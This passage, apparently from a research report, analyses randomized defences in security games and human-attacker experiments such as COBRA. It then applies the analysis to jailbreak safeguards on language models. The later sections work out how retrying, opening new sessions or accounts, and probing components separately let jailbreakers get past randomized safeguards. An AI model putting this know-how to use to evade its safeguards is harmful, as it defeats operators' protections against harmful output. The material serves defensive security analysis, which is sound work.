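When the attacker has few observations, lucky outcomes can offset the defender's loss. In another of their examples, the Stackelberg value is 0.5 and the attacker has three replies. A small error in the attacker's estimate leads to a reply that gives the defender 0, while a large error leads to one that gives the defender 1. With one observation, large errors are common and the defender gets 0.75. The payoff falls to about 0.36 with 11 observations and eventually settles at 0.25, because large errors become exponentially rare while small ones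 still lead the attacker to the wrong reply half the time. A defender who tested the Stackelberg mix only against attackers with one observation would conclude that secrecy helps.

### How far to move the mix

In the repair described earlier, the defender moves the mix slightly away from the boundary. A bigger move makes the attacker less likely to choose the wrong reply, but it also lowers the defender's payoff when the attacker chooses the right one.

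After *k* observations, the attacker's sampling error is proportional to 1/√*k*. The defender's move away from the Stackelberg strategy has to shrink slightly more slowly so that it stays larger than this error. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that the defender's shortfall from the Stackelberg value can then fall almost as fast as √(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of targets in a security game. More precisely, the main part of the shortfall is proportional to *n*/*k* raised to any chosen power below 1/2, and the rest vanishes faster. The guarantee holds even if the attacker doesn't break ties in the defender's favour.

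With two actions, the defender can only move the mix in one direction. With more, the mix usually sits at a corner where several boundaries meet, and the defender has to move it away from all of them at once. If the corner is narrow, the mix stays close to some boundary even after a fairly large move, so small errors can still produce the wrong reply. If there is no room inside the boundaries, the method doesn't work. The proof also requires at least 20 observations per target, multiplied by a factor that depends on the game, so it gives no guarantee for an attacker who has seen only a few draws.

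Their simulations are more encouraging. In the two small non-zero-sum games described above, the adjusted mix came close to the best mix they found by searching, even with few observations. In the random games with five targets, the adjusted mix's average shortfall fell in proportion to 1/√*k*, as the theory predicts.

Muthukumar and Sahai also give an upper limit on the gain from secrecy, which holds even in games that aren't zero-sum. The best mix for *k* observations can beat the Stackelberg value by at most a constant times *n*√(*n*/*k*). The constant depends on the payoffs, and they don't state its value, so a defender can't use this limit to decide whether 50 observations are many or few. Unlike the limit in zero-sum games, this one grows with the number of targets.

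### How common fragile mixes are

Outside zero-sum games, the defender's best mix is normally fragile. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, then with probability 1 the defender has a single best strategy. That strategy is either one fixed action, which is safe from this problem, or a mix that leaves the attacker indifferent between replies that give the defender different payoffs.

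A game in which each side has two actions illustrates the reason. The attacker gets 1 for matching the defender's action and 0 otherwise, so the attacker is indifferent only when the defender mixes the two actions evenly. At that mix, the attacker's two replies give the defender the same payoff only if two sums of payoffs are equal, which has probability 0 when the payoffs are random. If the defender's four payoffs are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the even mix is the defender's best strategy in about 40% of games, and it is fragile in practically all of those.

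The drop in payoff may still be small. Bulinski and colleagues show that the chance that a game has a mixed best strategy with a drop below a very small threshold is at most proportional to that threshold divided by the range of the payoffs. In the example, at most about 13% of games have a mixed best strategy with a drop below 0.1.

The problem doesn't arise in zero-sum games, because any two replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. A random draw of payoffs would never produce a zero-sum game or a security game, where the defender's payoff depends only on which target the attacker chooses and whether it has a guard. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover security games, but the same reasoning applies when the defender's payoffs are unrelated to the attacker's. The Stackelberg mix was fragile in most of the random security games that Muthukumar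 and Sahai simulated, which supports this.

A mix only just inside the boundary is still vulnerable to an attacker who sometimes makes a slightly suboptimal choice. Bulinski and colleagues suggest using a robust Stackelberg equilibrium, which Gan and colleagues proposed. The defender assumes that the attacker may choose any reply within a set distance of the best one, and prepares for the most harmful of these. However, Bulinski and colleagues say the method doesn't scale to large games. Muthukumar and Sahai's adjustment needs much less computation, but it protects only against sampling error.

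### Defenders who change the mix

Both sets of limits assume that the defender draws independently from one mix while the attacker watches. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a leader who can change its mix during repeated play. The follower sees only the rewards from its own actions, which it chooses with UCB1, a standard learning rule that favours actions with a high average reward so far and adds a bonus for rarely tried ones.

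The follower's choice then depends on its whole history of rewards, while the leader's current mix may differ a lot from its earlier ones. A leader can make an action look attractive for a while and then switch to a mix that exploits the follower's habit of choosing it. The limits on the gain from secrecy don't apply to this leader. But the paper's main theorem assumes the leader knows a great deal, including both sides' payoffs, how many times the follower has chosen each action so far, and the average reward the follower has received from each.

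## How people judge a random defence from a few observations

The attackers in the models so far count draws correctly, then apply Bayes' rule or trust the raw frequencies. Experiments suggest that people who have seen little of a random defence lean towards thinking every option is equally likely, and a defender can sometimes exploit this. But the defender's largest gains in those experiments probably had a different cause.

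### Leaning towards equal odds

People who know little about a set of possibilities tend to start by giving each one the same chance, so their estimates depend on how they divide up the possibilities. When asked how likely Sunday is to be hotter than any other day next week, people tend to think of two cases, Sunday or not Sunday, and lean towards 1/2. When asked how likely the hottest day is to be Sunday, they think of seven days and lean towards 1/7. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) reported this effect in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found a similar pull towards equal probabilities in the estimates that decision analysts collect.

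The partition priming effect seems real but inconsistent. Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated the 2003 studies in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* and considered the replication mostly successful, though some effects were weaker and depended more on context than they expected. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

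A defender who wants to exploit this tendency has to guess how the attacker divides up the possibilities. If three guards protect eight doors, someone who wonders which three doors have guards will lean towards a 3/8 chance for each door, while someone who wonders only whether one particular door has a guard may lean towards 1/2.

### How COBRA uses the bias

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, built this tendency into COBRA, the method for human attackers that Yin and colleagues compared with RECON. They took the idea from support theory, a psychological theory of how people assign probabilities to a set of events. COBRA's attacker believes that the probability of each configuration is

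*α* × (1 / number of configurations) + (1 − *α*) × (true probability).

Here *α* is a single number between 0 and 1, not the Dirichlet parameter of the same name. When *α* is 1, the attacker thinks all configurations are equally likely, and when it is 0, the attacker knows the true mix. The defender should choose a high *α* for an attacker who has seen little. The Dirichlet update also blends a prior with evidence, but it uses the sample the attacker happened to see, while COBRA uses the true mix and so ignores random variation between samples.

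COBRA also allows for imprecise choices by assuming that the attacker may choose any target whose expected payoff, according to the attacker's belief, is within *ε* of the best. It then finds the mix that gives the defender the highest true payoff if the attacker chooses whichever of these targets is worst for the defender.

The zero-sum game with one guard and two targets worth 1 and 0.4 shows how both parts work. The attacker chooses target 1 if they believe it is guarded with probability at most 0.714. If *α* is 0.5 and there is no margin, the defender can guard target 1 with probability 0.929, because the attacker estimates that probability as 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.929, or 0.714. With a margin of 0.1, COBRA lowers the probability to 0.786 so that target 1 looks clearly better to the attacker.

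| Defender's plan | Probability of guarding target 1 | Payoff if the attacker's *α* is 0.5 | Payoff if it is 0.3 | Payoff if it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg mix | 0.714 | −0.286 | −0.286 | −0.286 |
| COBRA, no margin | 0.929 | −0.071 | −0.371 | −0.371 |
| COBRA, margin of 0.1 | 0.786 | −0.214 | −0.214 | −0.314 |

Without a margin, the plan fails if the attacker's *α* is even slightly below 0.5. Adding the margin makes it work for any *α* of at least 0.25 but reduces the gain to a third.

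The plan without a margin also depends on the form of the blend. Psychologists have also proposed blending the odds instead of the probabilities. An attacker who does this with an *α* of 0.5 would perceive a true probability of 0.929 as about 0.78 and would attack target 2. Pita and colleagues chose the simpler version, which blends probabilities, because their solver could handle it.

### The pirate experiment

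To test COBRA, Pita and colleagues made a computer game in which three pirates guard eight doors, like dog teams guarding the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport. The player picks one door and wins points if it has no guard or loses points if it does. In the main experiment, 178 engineering students at the University of Southern California each played 14 games. Another 40 people played a follow-up, bringing the total to 2,960 games. Students in the main experiment started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents per point, and earned $13.09 on average.

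Before choosing, a player saw either 0, 5 or 20 draws, or the exact probability that each door was covered. The screen showed both sides' payoffs, and a separate window listed the draws so far. Of the four sets of payoffs, only the fourth was zero-sum. In the first three, a slightly suboptimal choice by the player could greatly reduce the defender's payoff.

Forty people played each combination of payoffs, defender's plan and amount of information, except that the same 40 choices served for every plan when players saw no draws. The table shows how COBRA compared with the Stackelberg mix, counting only statistically significant differences:

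| Payoffs | No draws | Five draws | 20 draws | Exact coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets 1 and 2 | COBRA better | COBRA better | COBRA better* | COBRA better* |
| Set 3 | COBRA better | No clear difference | No clear difference | Stackelberg better |
| Set 4 (zero-sum) | No clear difference | COBRA better | Same mix | Same mix |

\* With *α* kept at its value for five draws.

For the comparisons with five or more draws, Pita and colleagues used a test that drops the highest and lowest results before averaging. This makes sense for uneven data, but a security force may care most about the lowest results.

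### Where the gains came from

The games without any draws fit the equal-odds theory well. In the second set of payoffs, a player who thinks every door has a 3/8 chance of a guard values doors 4, 7 and 1 at about 5.5, 4.9 and 3.9 points, and the next best at 2.4. With *α* at 1 and *ε* at 2.5, COBRA therefore keeps the three guards permanently at those doors. Of the 40 players, 25 chose one of those doors, and the defender averaged 0.7 points. With *α* at 0, the same choices would have given the defender −1.46. However, people who went for the biggest prizes would have made similar choices, and the experiment didn't record what players believed.

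The zero-sum game provides clearer evidence about learning. The Stackelberg mix guarantees the defender about −1.51. With *α* at 0.75, COBRA guards four valuable doors more heavily, so an attack on any of them gives the defender −0.50. But it leaves others open, and an attack on the worst of these gives −3. After five draws, 52.5% of players chose one of the four well-guarded doors, and COBRA did significantly better than the Stackelberg mix. After 20 draws, only 25% chose one of those doors, and COBRA did worse than the Stackelberg mix. In this game, the defender's advantage from the bias disappeared between five and 20 draws.

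The equal-odds bias can't easily explain the results for the first set of payoffs. Even when players saw the exact coverage and had nothing left to learn about it, the Stackelberg mix averaged −2.19 and COBRA averaged −0.33, with *α* kept at its value for five draws. Under the Stackelberg mix, six of the eight doors were worth almost the same to the player, about 1.4 points, but the defender's payoff at those doors ranged from 0.39 to −4.57. Only five of the 40 players chose the door that was best for the defender. This is the fragility described in the previous section, and it hurts the defender even when the attacker knows the mix. A version of COBRA with the margin but without the bias also beat the Stackelberg mix in this game.

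Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to compare options when coverage is spread very evenly, so a moderately uneven mix makes their choices easier to predict. If so, *α* partly controls how complicated the mix looks, and a value that performs well does not necessarily measure what attackers believe.

### Setting the parameter

Pita and colleagues had no reliable way to choose *α*. For the first two sets of payoffs, they ran trial games and checked whether results after five or 20 draws were more like those with no draws or those with exact coverage. This gave an *α* of 0.37 in one game and 0.54 in the other for five draws, and 0.03 and 0.41 for 20. For the other two sets, they simply picked 0.75 for five draws and 0.25 for 20. They set the margin at 2.5 points, partly so that COBRA's mixes would differ noticeably from the alternatives.

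In slides presenting their own model, An and colleagues criticize COBRA for relying on hand-tuned parameters. But users of their model also have to choose the strength of the prior, which is no easier to observe than *α*. The slides list experiments with people as future work, so they contain no evidence that real attackers update by Bayes' rule.

In a later experiment, reported in *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, Pita, Yang and colleagues (2011) showed 33 people five draws in each of 24 games with eight gates and three guards. An *α* of 0.55 best fitted their choices. A Bayesian attacker would give the prior that much weight after five draws if the prior were worth about six imaginary draws. In most of An and colleagues' simulations the prior was worth 55, which would give it a weight of 0.92 at the same point. The games differed, so the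 comparison is loose, but it suggests that people learn much faster than the simulated attackers. If so, the simulations overstate what a defender gains from secrecy.

In a second round with 37 new players, Pita and colleagues tested an alternative to COBRA based on quantal response, the model in which people occasionally make mistaken choices. Adding the equal-odds bias to this model raised the defender's average payoff in all four games, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the bias, because they tried seven versions with it and only one without, and the best of seven would often come out ahead by chance.

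One game in that round shows how much people can learn from five draws. Under the defender's mix, gate 4 was guarded 15% of the time and gate 6 62% of the time. Both gates offered a prize of 9 points, but the penalty was 8 at gate 4 and 4 at gate 6. If every gate were equally likely to be guarded, gate 6 would be worth about 4.1 points to the player and gate 4 about 2.6. Yet half of the 18 players chose gate 4, which had the highest true value. Most of them had probably noticed that it was rarely guarded.

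For *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues (2012) recruited a broader group of 253 people online, who played 5,956 games with full, limited or no observation. The short paper describes the methods but gives no payoffs. *Sequential Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski, 2022) extends the equal-odds model to games with several moves.

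### From volunteers to real attackers

Students in these games lost only a few cents for picking the wrong door, and nobody risked arrest, paid for an observation or had to work out the payoffs. Pita (2012), in *The Human Element*, argues that ordinary volunteers are still a reasonable substitute for terrorists, because studies have mostly found terrorists psychologically normal. That answers the objection that terrorists are irrational, but it doesn't show that they judge a patrol the way a student judges a list of draws. Pita also cites research that terrorists tend to avoid risk, and suggests testing risk-averse people in future.

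There is also little evidence on how long real attackers watch. An and colleagues cite Southers (2011) as saying that terrorists use surveillance to choose targets and may cut it short for fear of detection. However, they don't report how many observations attackers made in any real case, and the 20 days of watching in their airport example is only an illustration. Southers was also not a neutral judge of the model, since he promoted the ARMOR system, for which Pita thanks him. Pita mentions several arrests of people plotting to attack Los Angeles airport, but these are evidence of a threat, not of how long the plotters watched.

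A defender can therefore learn something from the laboratory results about how people respond to five or 20 draws, but not how many draws an attacker will observe. An and colleagues suggest estimating that number from intelligence or expert advice. Expert opinion may be the best information available, but a defender who uses it should allow a wide range, especially since underestimating the number does more harm than overestimating it.

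### What a defender can use

In a game that is not zero-sum, the defender can start by making the mix safe against the attacker's near-best choices, without guessing what the attacker believes. COBRA's margin does this, but gives no protection if the attacker's choice falls outside it. MATCH, a 2012 method by Pita and colleagues, instead limits the defender's loss in proportion to the attacker's mistake. If the attacker gives up 2 points by choosing a worse target, the defender loses at most 2*β*, where *β* is a chosen number. Pita reports that a patrol system for the US Coast Guard has used MATCH since 2012.

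In a zero-sum game with a single attack, the optimal Stackelberg mix is already safe, so the defender should exploit the bias only if most attackers are people who have seen very few draws. In the pirate game, an attacker who knew the coverage under the plan with *α* at 0.75 would choose a door that is never guarded, giving the defender −3 instead of −1.51. Even if every other attacker chose one of the four well-guarded doors, the plan would benefit the defender only if fewer than about 40% of attackers knew the coverage. Only about half of the real players chose those doors, so the true limit is lower.

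An automated attacker that logs every result and calculates frequencies would not lean towards equal odds unless its programmer gave it such a prior. Its estimate can still be wrong after a few draws, but only because of sampling error, which COBRA does not model. A language model that chooses its own next attempt might share the human bias, but these experiments tested only people. An AI operator who expects automated probing should therefore set *α* to 0 unless tests on such attackers support a higher value.

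## What a jailbreaker learns from each query, and what retrying does

A jailbreaker who needs only one success rarely has to learn the operator's mix. If they can keep trying, they will usually succeed long before they have enough results to measure how often each method works. An operator who randomizes should therefore worry less about how fast attackers learn the mix than about how many draws they get and how much harm the first success does.

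### From guards and targets to safeguards

With jailbreak methods as the targets, an attack succeeds when a harmful answer reaches the user. A method's bypass rate is the probability that one attempt gets through a randomly drawn configuration, so it equals 1 minus the coverage probability. For example, the method that 12 of the 20 committees of judge models catch has a bypass rate of 0.4. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a method may get through a given configuration only some of the time. The bypass rate is then the method's average chance of getting through, taken over all the configurations. The same definition works for a safeguard like *SmoothLLM* (2023), which randomly changes characters in the user's prompt, with each possible set of changes counted as a configuration.

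A method's bypass rate depends on the fraction of configurations it beats, so beating 30 out of 100 gives the same rate as beating 3 out of 10. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a huge pool of random choices may not make attacks proportionally harder, because an attack that works against a moderate number of the choices often works against the rest.

Unlike the attacker in An and colleagues' security game, a jailbreaker sees only whether an attempt got through. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes the same restriction for someone probing a randomized classifier, who sees the verdict "legitimate" or "malicious" but not the scores or random numbers behind it. A jailbreaker who tries one method learns about others only if they know which methods the same configurations tend to block.

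Each query a jailbreaker sends both tests the defense and tries to get a harmful answer, so they have no separate observation stage. When they discover that a method works, they already have a harmful answer.

Finally, an attacker whose attempt fails may be able to try again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, borrowing the term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. They have in mind systems where a query takes few resources and is safe for the attacker, and the reward for fooling the system is high. Many chatbots fit this description.

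### The chance of success after several tries

Suppose the operator draws a new configuration for every query, and a method has a bypass rate of *p*. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. The draws are independent, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

and the first success takes 1/*p* tries on average.

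| Bypass rate | Average tries to the first success | Chance of a success within 10 tries | Tries needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 99.9% | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 22 |
| 5% | 20 | 40% | 45 |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 2,302 |

Halving the bypass rate roughly doubles the number of tries an attacker needs. This may stop someone typing prompts by hand, but it does little against a program that sends thousands of queries.

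Retrying doesn't change which mix is best when the operator redraws for every query and all the methods would do equal harm. For any number of tries, the attacker's chance of success rises with the bypass rate, so the operator should still make the highest bypass rate as low as possible. But retrying makes even the best mix less effective. An attacker who knows a gap in a fixed configuration gets through on the first try. Against a mix with a bypass rate of 10%, the attacker fails 90% of the time with one try but only 10% of the time with 22. So if the first success does all the harm, randomizing helps little against an attacker who can retry many times.

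The formula applies to one method used for one harmful request, and it can mislead an operator who measures an average over many requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula and confirms that it fits records of repeated jailbreak attempts on individual requests. It also shows that the average success rate over all the requests can rise much more slowly, because a few very hard requests take many attempts to succeed.

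Suppose the bypass rates for different requests are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, with an average of 10%. After 22 tries at each request, the average chance of success is about 78%, compared with 90% if every request had a rate of exactly 10%. Reaching an average of 99% takes 499 tries per request instead of 44. This slower average should only partly reassure an operator, because an attacker making one of the easiest requests, with a bypass rate of 20%, still has a 99% chance of getting an answer within 22 tries.

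### Learning the mix takes longer than succeeding

Now suppose an attacker has two methods, one with a bypass rate of 10% and one with 5%, and doesn't know which is which. A standard formula, given by Select Statistics, estimates how many tries of each method they would need to tell them apart:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. With bypass rates of 0.10 and 0.05, the attacker needs about 431 tries of each method, or 862 in total, to tell the methods apart. By then they will have had about 65 successes. The first success takes 10 tries on average with the better method and 20 with the worse one.

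Bigger differences in success rate take fewer tries to detect. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the Cambridge brain-research unit MRC CBU, lists 201 tries per group to distinguish rates of 10% and 20%, and 21 per group for 10% and 50%. Even in the second case, the attacker would average about 12 or 13 successes during the test.

A jailbreaker can act on much weaker evidence than these scientific standards of proof require. But if they need only one success, learning which method the operator's secret strategy makes better would save them only about three queries. An attacker who alternates between the 10% and 5% methods needs about 13 tries on average to succeed once, and one who uses the better method from the start needs 10.

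Learning which method works better helps an attacker more if they want many successes. In 10,000 tries, the better method succeeds about 1,000 times and the worse one about 500 times. An attacker who tries each method 431 times and then uses the better one for the rest gets only about 22 fewer successes than one who uses the better method from the start.

Secrecy can also matter a great deal when most methods never work. If an attacker has 100 methods and only one can succeed, with a 10% chance per try, choosing a method at random each time takes 1,000 tries on average to get one success. An attacker who knew the right method would need only 10. Hiding which method works therefore helps the operator until the first success reveals it.

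### When every configuration has a gap

Suppose the operator has five configurations, each of which blocks four of five known methods and leaves a different one open. The operator chooses among them with equal probability, so every method has a bypass rate of 20%.

If the operator draws one configuration and keeps it, the attacker can try the methods one after another. The open method is equally likely to be anywhere in their list of five, so they need 3 tries on average to find it. After that, the same method works every time. If the operator redraws for every query, past failures don't help the attacker. Each try has a 20% chance of success whichever method they choose, so each success takes 5 tries on average.

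| Number of successes the attacker wants | Average tries if the configuration stays the same | Average tries if it changes with every query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 12 | 50 |
| 100 | 102 | 500 |

Computer-security researchers faced the same problem long before chatbots. Many operating systems place parts of a program at random positions in memory, so an attacker has to guess where they are. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) show that with *K* possible positions, an attacker needs (*K* + 1)/2 guesses on average if the layout stays the same and *K* if it changes after every guess. The system they studied had 65,536 possibilities, so changing the layout after every guess would have raised the average from about 32,768 guesses to 65,536. They conclude that changing the layout can at most double the attacker's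 work, and that adding more possible positions would help far more.

That conclusion assumes that only the first success matters, as when a single success gives the attacker control of the machine. Redrawing adds much more work for an attacker who needs a new success for every harmful answer. In the game with five configurations, the ratio between the two columns of the table rises from 5/3 for one success towards 5 for many. Shacham and colleagues also note that frequent redrawing limits the damage if the layout leaks in some other way.

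Redrawing helps the defender here by making the attacker's list of failures useless. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to IP Address* describes the same effect in computer networks that contain decoy machines. An attacker who identifies a decoy adds its address to a blacklist and can eventually rule out every decoy. If the defender reassigns the addresses at random, the attacker has to start again.

### When most configurations have no gap

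Redrawing the configuration for every query can also make a safeguard much worse. Suppose the attacker has only one method, which always beats one configuration in ten and never beats the other nine. If the operator picks a configuration at random and keeps it, the attacker has a 10% chance of success however long they try. If the operator redraws for every query, the attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries.

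Lucas and colleagues make this argument about image classifiers. If a classifier labels an image correctly with probability *p* on each fresh random draw, it labels that image correctly *N* times in a row with probability *p*^*N*. A classifier that keeps one random draw gives the same label every time, so the attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the image.

An attacker averages the same number of successes whether the defender keeps one configuration or redraws it for each try. In 22 tries, a fixed configuration gives a 10% chance of 22 successes and a 90% chance of none, an average of 2.2. Redrawing gives a 10% chance of success on each try, which also averages 2.2 but spreads the successes over many more attackers.

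The operator therefore has to decide how harm grows with the number of successes. If the attacker wants dangerous instructions that they can copy and reuse, the first success does nearly all the harm, and keeping one configuration is much safer. If each success produces one abusive message, and each message does equal harm, the average harm is the same either way. Redrawing can even be safer when the attacker needs several successes in a limited number of tries. For example, the chance of at least five successes in 22 tries is about 6% with redrawing and 10% with a fixed configuration.

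The 10% ceiling holds only if the other nine configurations never let the method through. If each lets it through on 1% of tries, perhaps because the model's wording varies, the attacker's chance of success against a fixed configuration rises to about 28% after 22 tries and 67% after 100. Lucas and colleagues made their classifiers fully repeatable by fixing the starting point of the random-number generator. An operator who wants the full benefit of a fixed configuration would also have to remove the randomness from the model's answers.

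A bigger weakness is that jailbreakers can switch methods, while the attacker in Lucas and colleagues' argument repeats the same input. The game with five configurations shows how much this matters. Suppose the attacker knows only some of the five methods:

| Methods the attacker knows | Highest chance of success against a fixed configuration | When redrawing for every query becomes worse for the operator |
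|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | From the second try |
| 2 | 40% | From the third try |
| 3 | 60% | From the fifth try |
| 4 | 80% | From the eighth try |
| 5 | 100% | Never |

A fixed configuration is better at limiting the chance of at least one success when an attacker has few methods and many tries, while redrawing is better when the attacker has many methods and few tries. Jailbreakers keep finding and sharing new methods, so an operator who keeps one configuration for months should expect the limit in the middle column to rise.

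Redrawing the configuration, however often, doesn't help against a method that beats every configuration. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight reach the same conclusion about software attacks that don't depend on anything the defender randomizes.

### Choosing the redraw unit

Between redrawing for every query and never redrawing, the operator can keep a configuration for a set number of queries. Evans and colleagues give a formula for this. Let *P*(*m*) be the chance that an attacker succeeds within *m* tries against one configuration. If the defender redraws after every *m* tries, the chance of at least one success over *j* configurations is

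1 − (1 − *P*(*m*))ʲ.

In the game with five configurations and five known methods, *P*(*m*) is *m*/5 until it reaches 1. In the game where one method beats one configuration in ten, *P*(*m*) is always 1/10. For ten tries, this gives:

| Operator redraws after | Five gaps: chance of a success | Five gaps: average successes | One gap in ten: chance of a success | One gap in ten: average successes |
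|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every query | 89% | 2 | 65% | 1 |
| 2 queries | 92% | 3 | 41% | 1 |
| 5 queries | 100% | 6 | 19% | 1 |
| 10 queries | 100% | 8 | 10% | 1 |

If every configuration has a gap, redrawing the configuration less often barely changes the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once, but it multiplies the number of successes. If most configurations have no gap, redrawing less often makes the attacker much less likely to succeed at all, without changing the average number of successes.

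The table assumes that the operator controls when the draw changes. If the operator redraws for each session, the user can usually get a new draw by starting a new session. This combines the disadvantages of both schedules. If the method works in one draw out of ten, an attacker can leave each session where it fails and stay in the first where it works. In 22 tries, they still have a 90% chance of at least one success, and they average about 14 successes instead of 2.2. An operator who redraws for each session should therefore check how easily users can start a new one.

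Giving each account a fixed configuration has the same weakness if accounts are easy to open. If one configuration in ten has a gap, an attacker has a 10% chance of success with one account and a 90% chance after trying 22 accounts once each. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* for services that monitor many requests together. If attackers can retry through accounts that the service can't link, and the service may wrongly block only a small fixed share of legitimate requests, the attackers' chance of success approaches certainty.

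The operator can avoid this problem by using one configuration for all users and changing it every day or week. New accounts then give an attacker no extra draws. With one gap in ten and a daily change, the attacker needs 22 days instead of 22 queries for a 90% chance of success. But the gap is open to all users on the same day, and one person who finds it can tell everyone else. Shacham and colleagues exploited a similar weakness in a web server that ran many copies of a program with the same memory layout, so an attacker who worked out the layout of one copy knew them all.

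Some of these arrangements work better together. For example, an operator could give each account its own configuration and change it every week. A person with one account would then get one draw a week, and a gap found in one account would usually not exist in another.

### Identifying a configuration that stays in force

An attacker who faces the same configuration for long enough may be able to identify it. Suppose they know the possible configurations and which methods each one blocks, and that the same method always gives the same result against the same configuration. Each query then has two possible outcomes, so it can be guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining configurations. With *K* configurations, the attacker needs at least log₂(*K*) queries, rounded up, in the worst case. This is 3 queries for 5 configurations, 5 for 20, and 7 for 100.

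Identifying the configuration can take much longer than this minimum. When each of five configurations leaves a different method open, a failed attempt rules out only one, and the attacker may need four tries. Trying a method that 12 of 20 committees catch reveals much more, because it leaves either 12 possibilities or 8. If the model's answers vary, the attacker also has to repeat some tests.

An attacker who needs only one success rarely has to identify the configuration. An answer rules out the most configurations when the method works against about half of them, so an attacker who learns as fast as possible also succeeds about half the time. Identifying the configuration helps more when the attacker wants many successes, or wants several kinds of harmful answer that need different methods. It also helps more if ordinary requests reveal the configuration, since the attacker can then identify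 it before making any harmful request.

Sometimes an attacker can identify a configuration piece by piece. For example, five system prompts and 20 committees make 100 possible configurations. If a refusal reveals whether the prompt or the committee caused it, the attacker may be able to test the prompts and committees separately, checking at most 25 possibilities instead of 100.

Evans and colleagues study an extreme example of this in software, where the defender's random key has four parts with 256 possible values each. An attacker who has to guess the whole key at once faces more than four billion combinations, but one who can confirm each part separately needs at most 1,024 guesses. Redrawing the key helps much more against the second attacker, who has to start again from the first part. If the defender redraws it after every 100 guesses, that attacker's chance of success within 1,000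 guesses falls from near certainty to about 1%.

That figure comes from applying their formula directly, and it is more favorable to the defender than their own summary. They call redrawing after every 50 or 100 guesses ineffective because the attacker's chance of success quickly exceeds 90%. But an attacker would need about 250,000 guesses to reach 90% by their formula when the defender redraws after every 100. Whether that counts as quick depends on how easily the attacker can send queries.

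An AI operator is unlikely to gain as much from redrawing, because few safeguards have close to four billion configurations. Hiding which component blocked a request in refusals would be easier, and the attacker would then have to distinguish all 100 configurations.

### Which rate matters

A randomized safeguard can lose its protection in several ways, at very different speeds:

| What the operator is relying on | How quickly it shrinks | When it matters most |
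|---|---|---|
| The attacker not knowing the mix | The limit on the gain falls roughly as 1/√*k* after *k* observations, as Blum and colleagues proved for zero-sum games with a single attack | The attacker watches first and can strike only once |
| Every attempt failing, with a new draw each time | (1 − *p*)ⁿ after *n* tries | The first success does most of the harm, and the attacker can get new draws |
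| Every attempt failing, with one configuration throughout | It falls as the attacker works through their methods, then stays at the share of configurations that none of those methods beats | The first success does most of the harm, and the attacker can't get a new draw |
| Most attempts failing, with a new draw each time | It stays at 1 − *p* per try, where *p* is the bypass rate of the attacker's best method | Harm grows with the number of successes |

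The first two rates differ a lot even for short attacks. Increasing the number of observations from 10 to 40 roughly halves the limit on what the defender can gain from secrecy. Against a redrawn safeguard with a 10% bypass rate, the chance that every try fails drops from 35% after 10 tries to 1.5% after 40.

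## Tests of randomized defences against attackers who retry

In experiments on image classifiers, random noise made attackers send more queries, but many attackers still succeeded. Fewer studies have tested randomized safeguards on language models, and most count how often a fixed set of jailbreaks works without measuring what happens when an attacker retries the same prompt.

### Noise against an attacker who searches

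Researchers first proposed randomized defences for spam filters and image classifiers. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) randomized both the training and the use of detectors for spam and network intrusions, and found them harder to evade. That year, Xie and colleagues claimed that randomly transforming each image made a classifier much more robust. Lucas and colleagues recount that a later team, also led by Xie, overcame that defence by using the same transformations in the attack.

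A common attack on an image classifier changes the image slightly, checks whether the classifier's score for the right answer has fallen, and keeps the change if it has. After many such steps, the classifier gives the wrong answer. Random noise in the scores makes this comparison less reliable. Suppose a change lowers the true score by 0.01, but noise shifts each reading by about 0.02 in either direction. The attacker then misjudges the change about 36% of the time. Sending both images ten times and averaging the scores cuts the error rate to about 13%, but takes ten times as many queries.

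Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that even a little noise defeats most attacks of this kind. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, objected that this overestimates how well small noise works, because an attacker can respond by making bigger changes to the image. In their tests, one standard attack almost never failed when those changes were as large as the noise.

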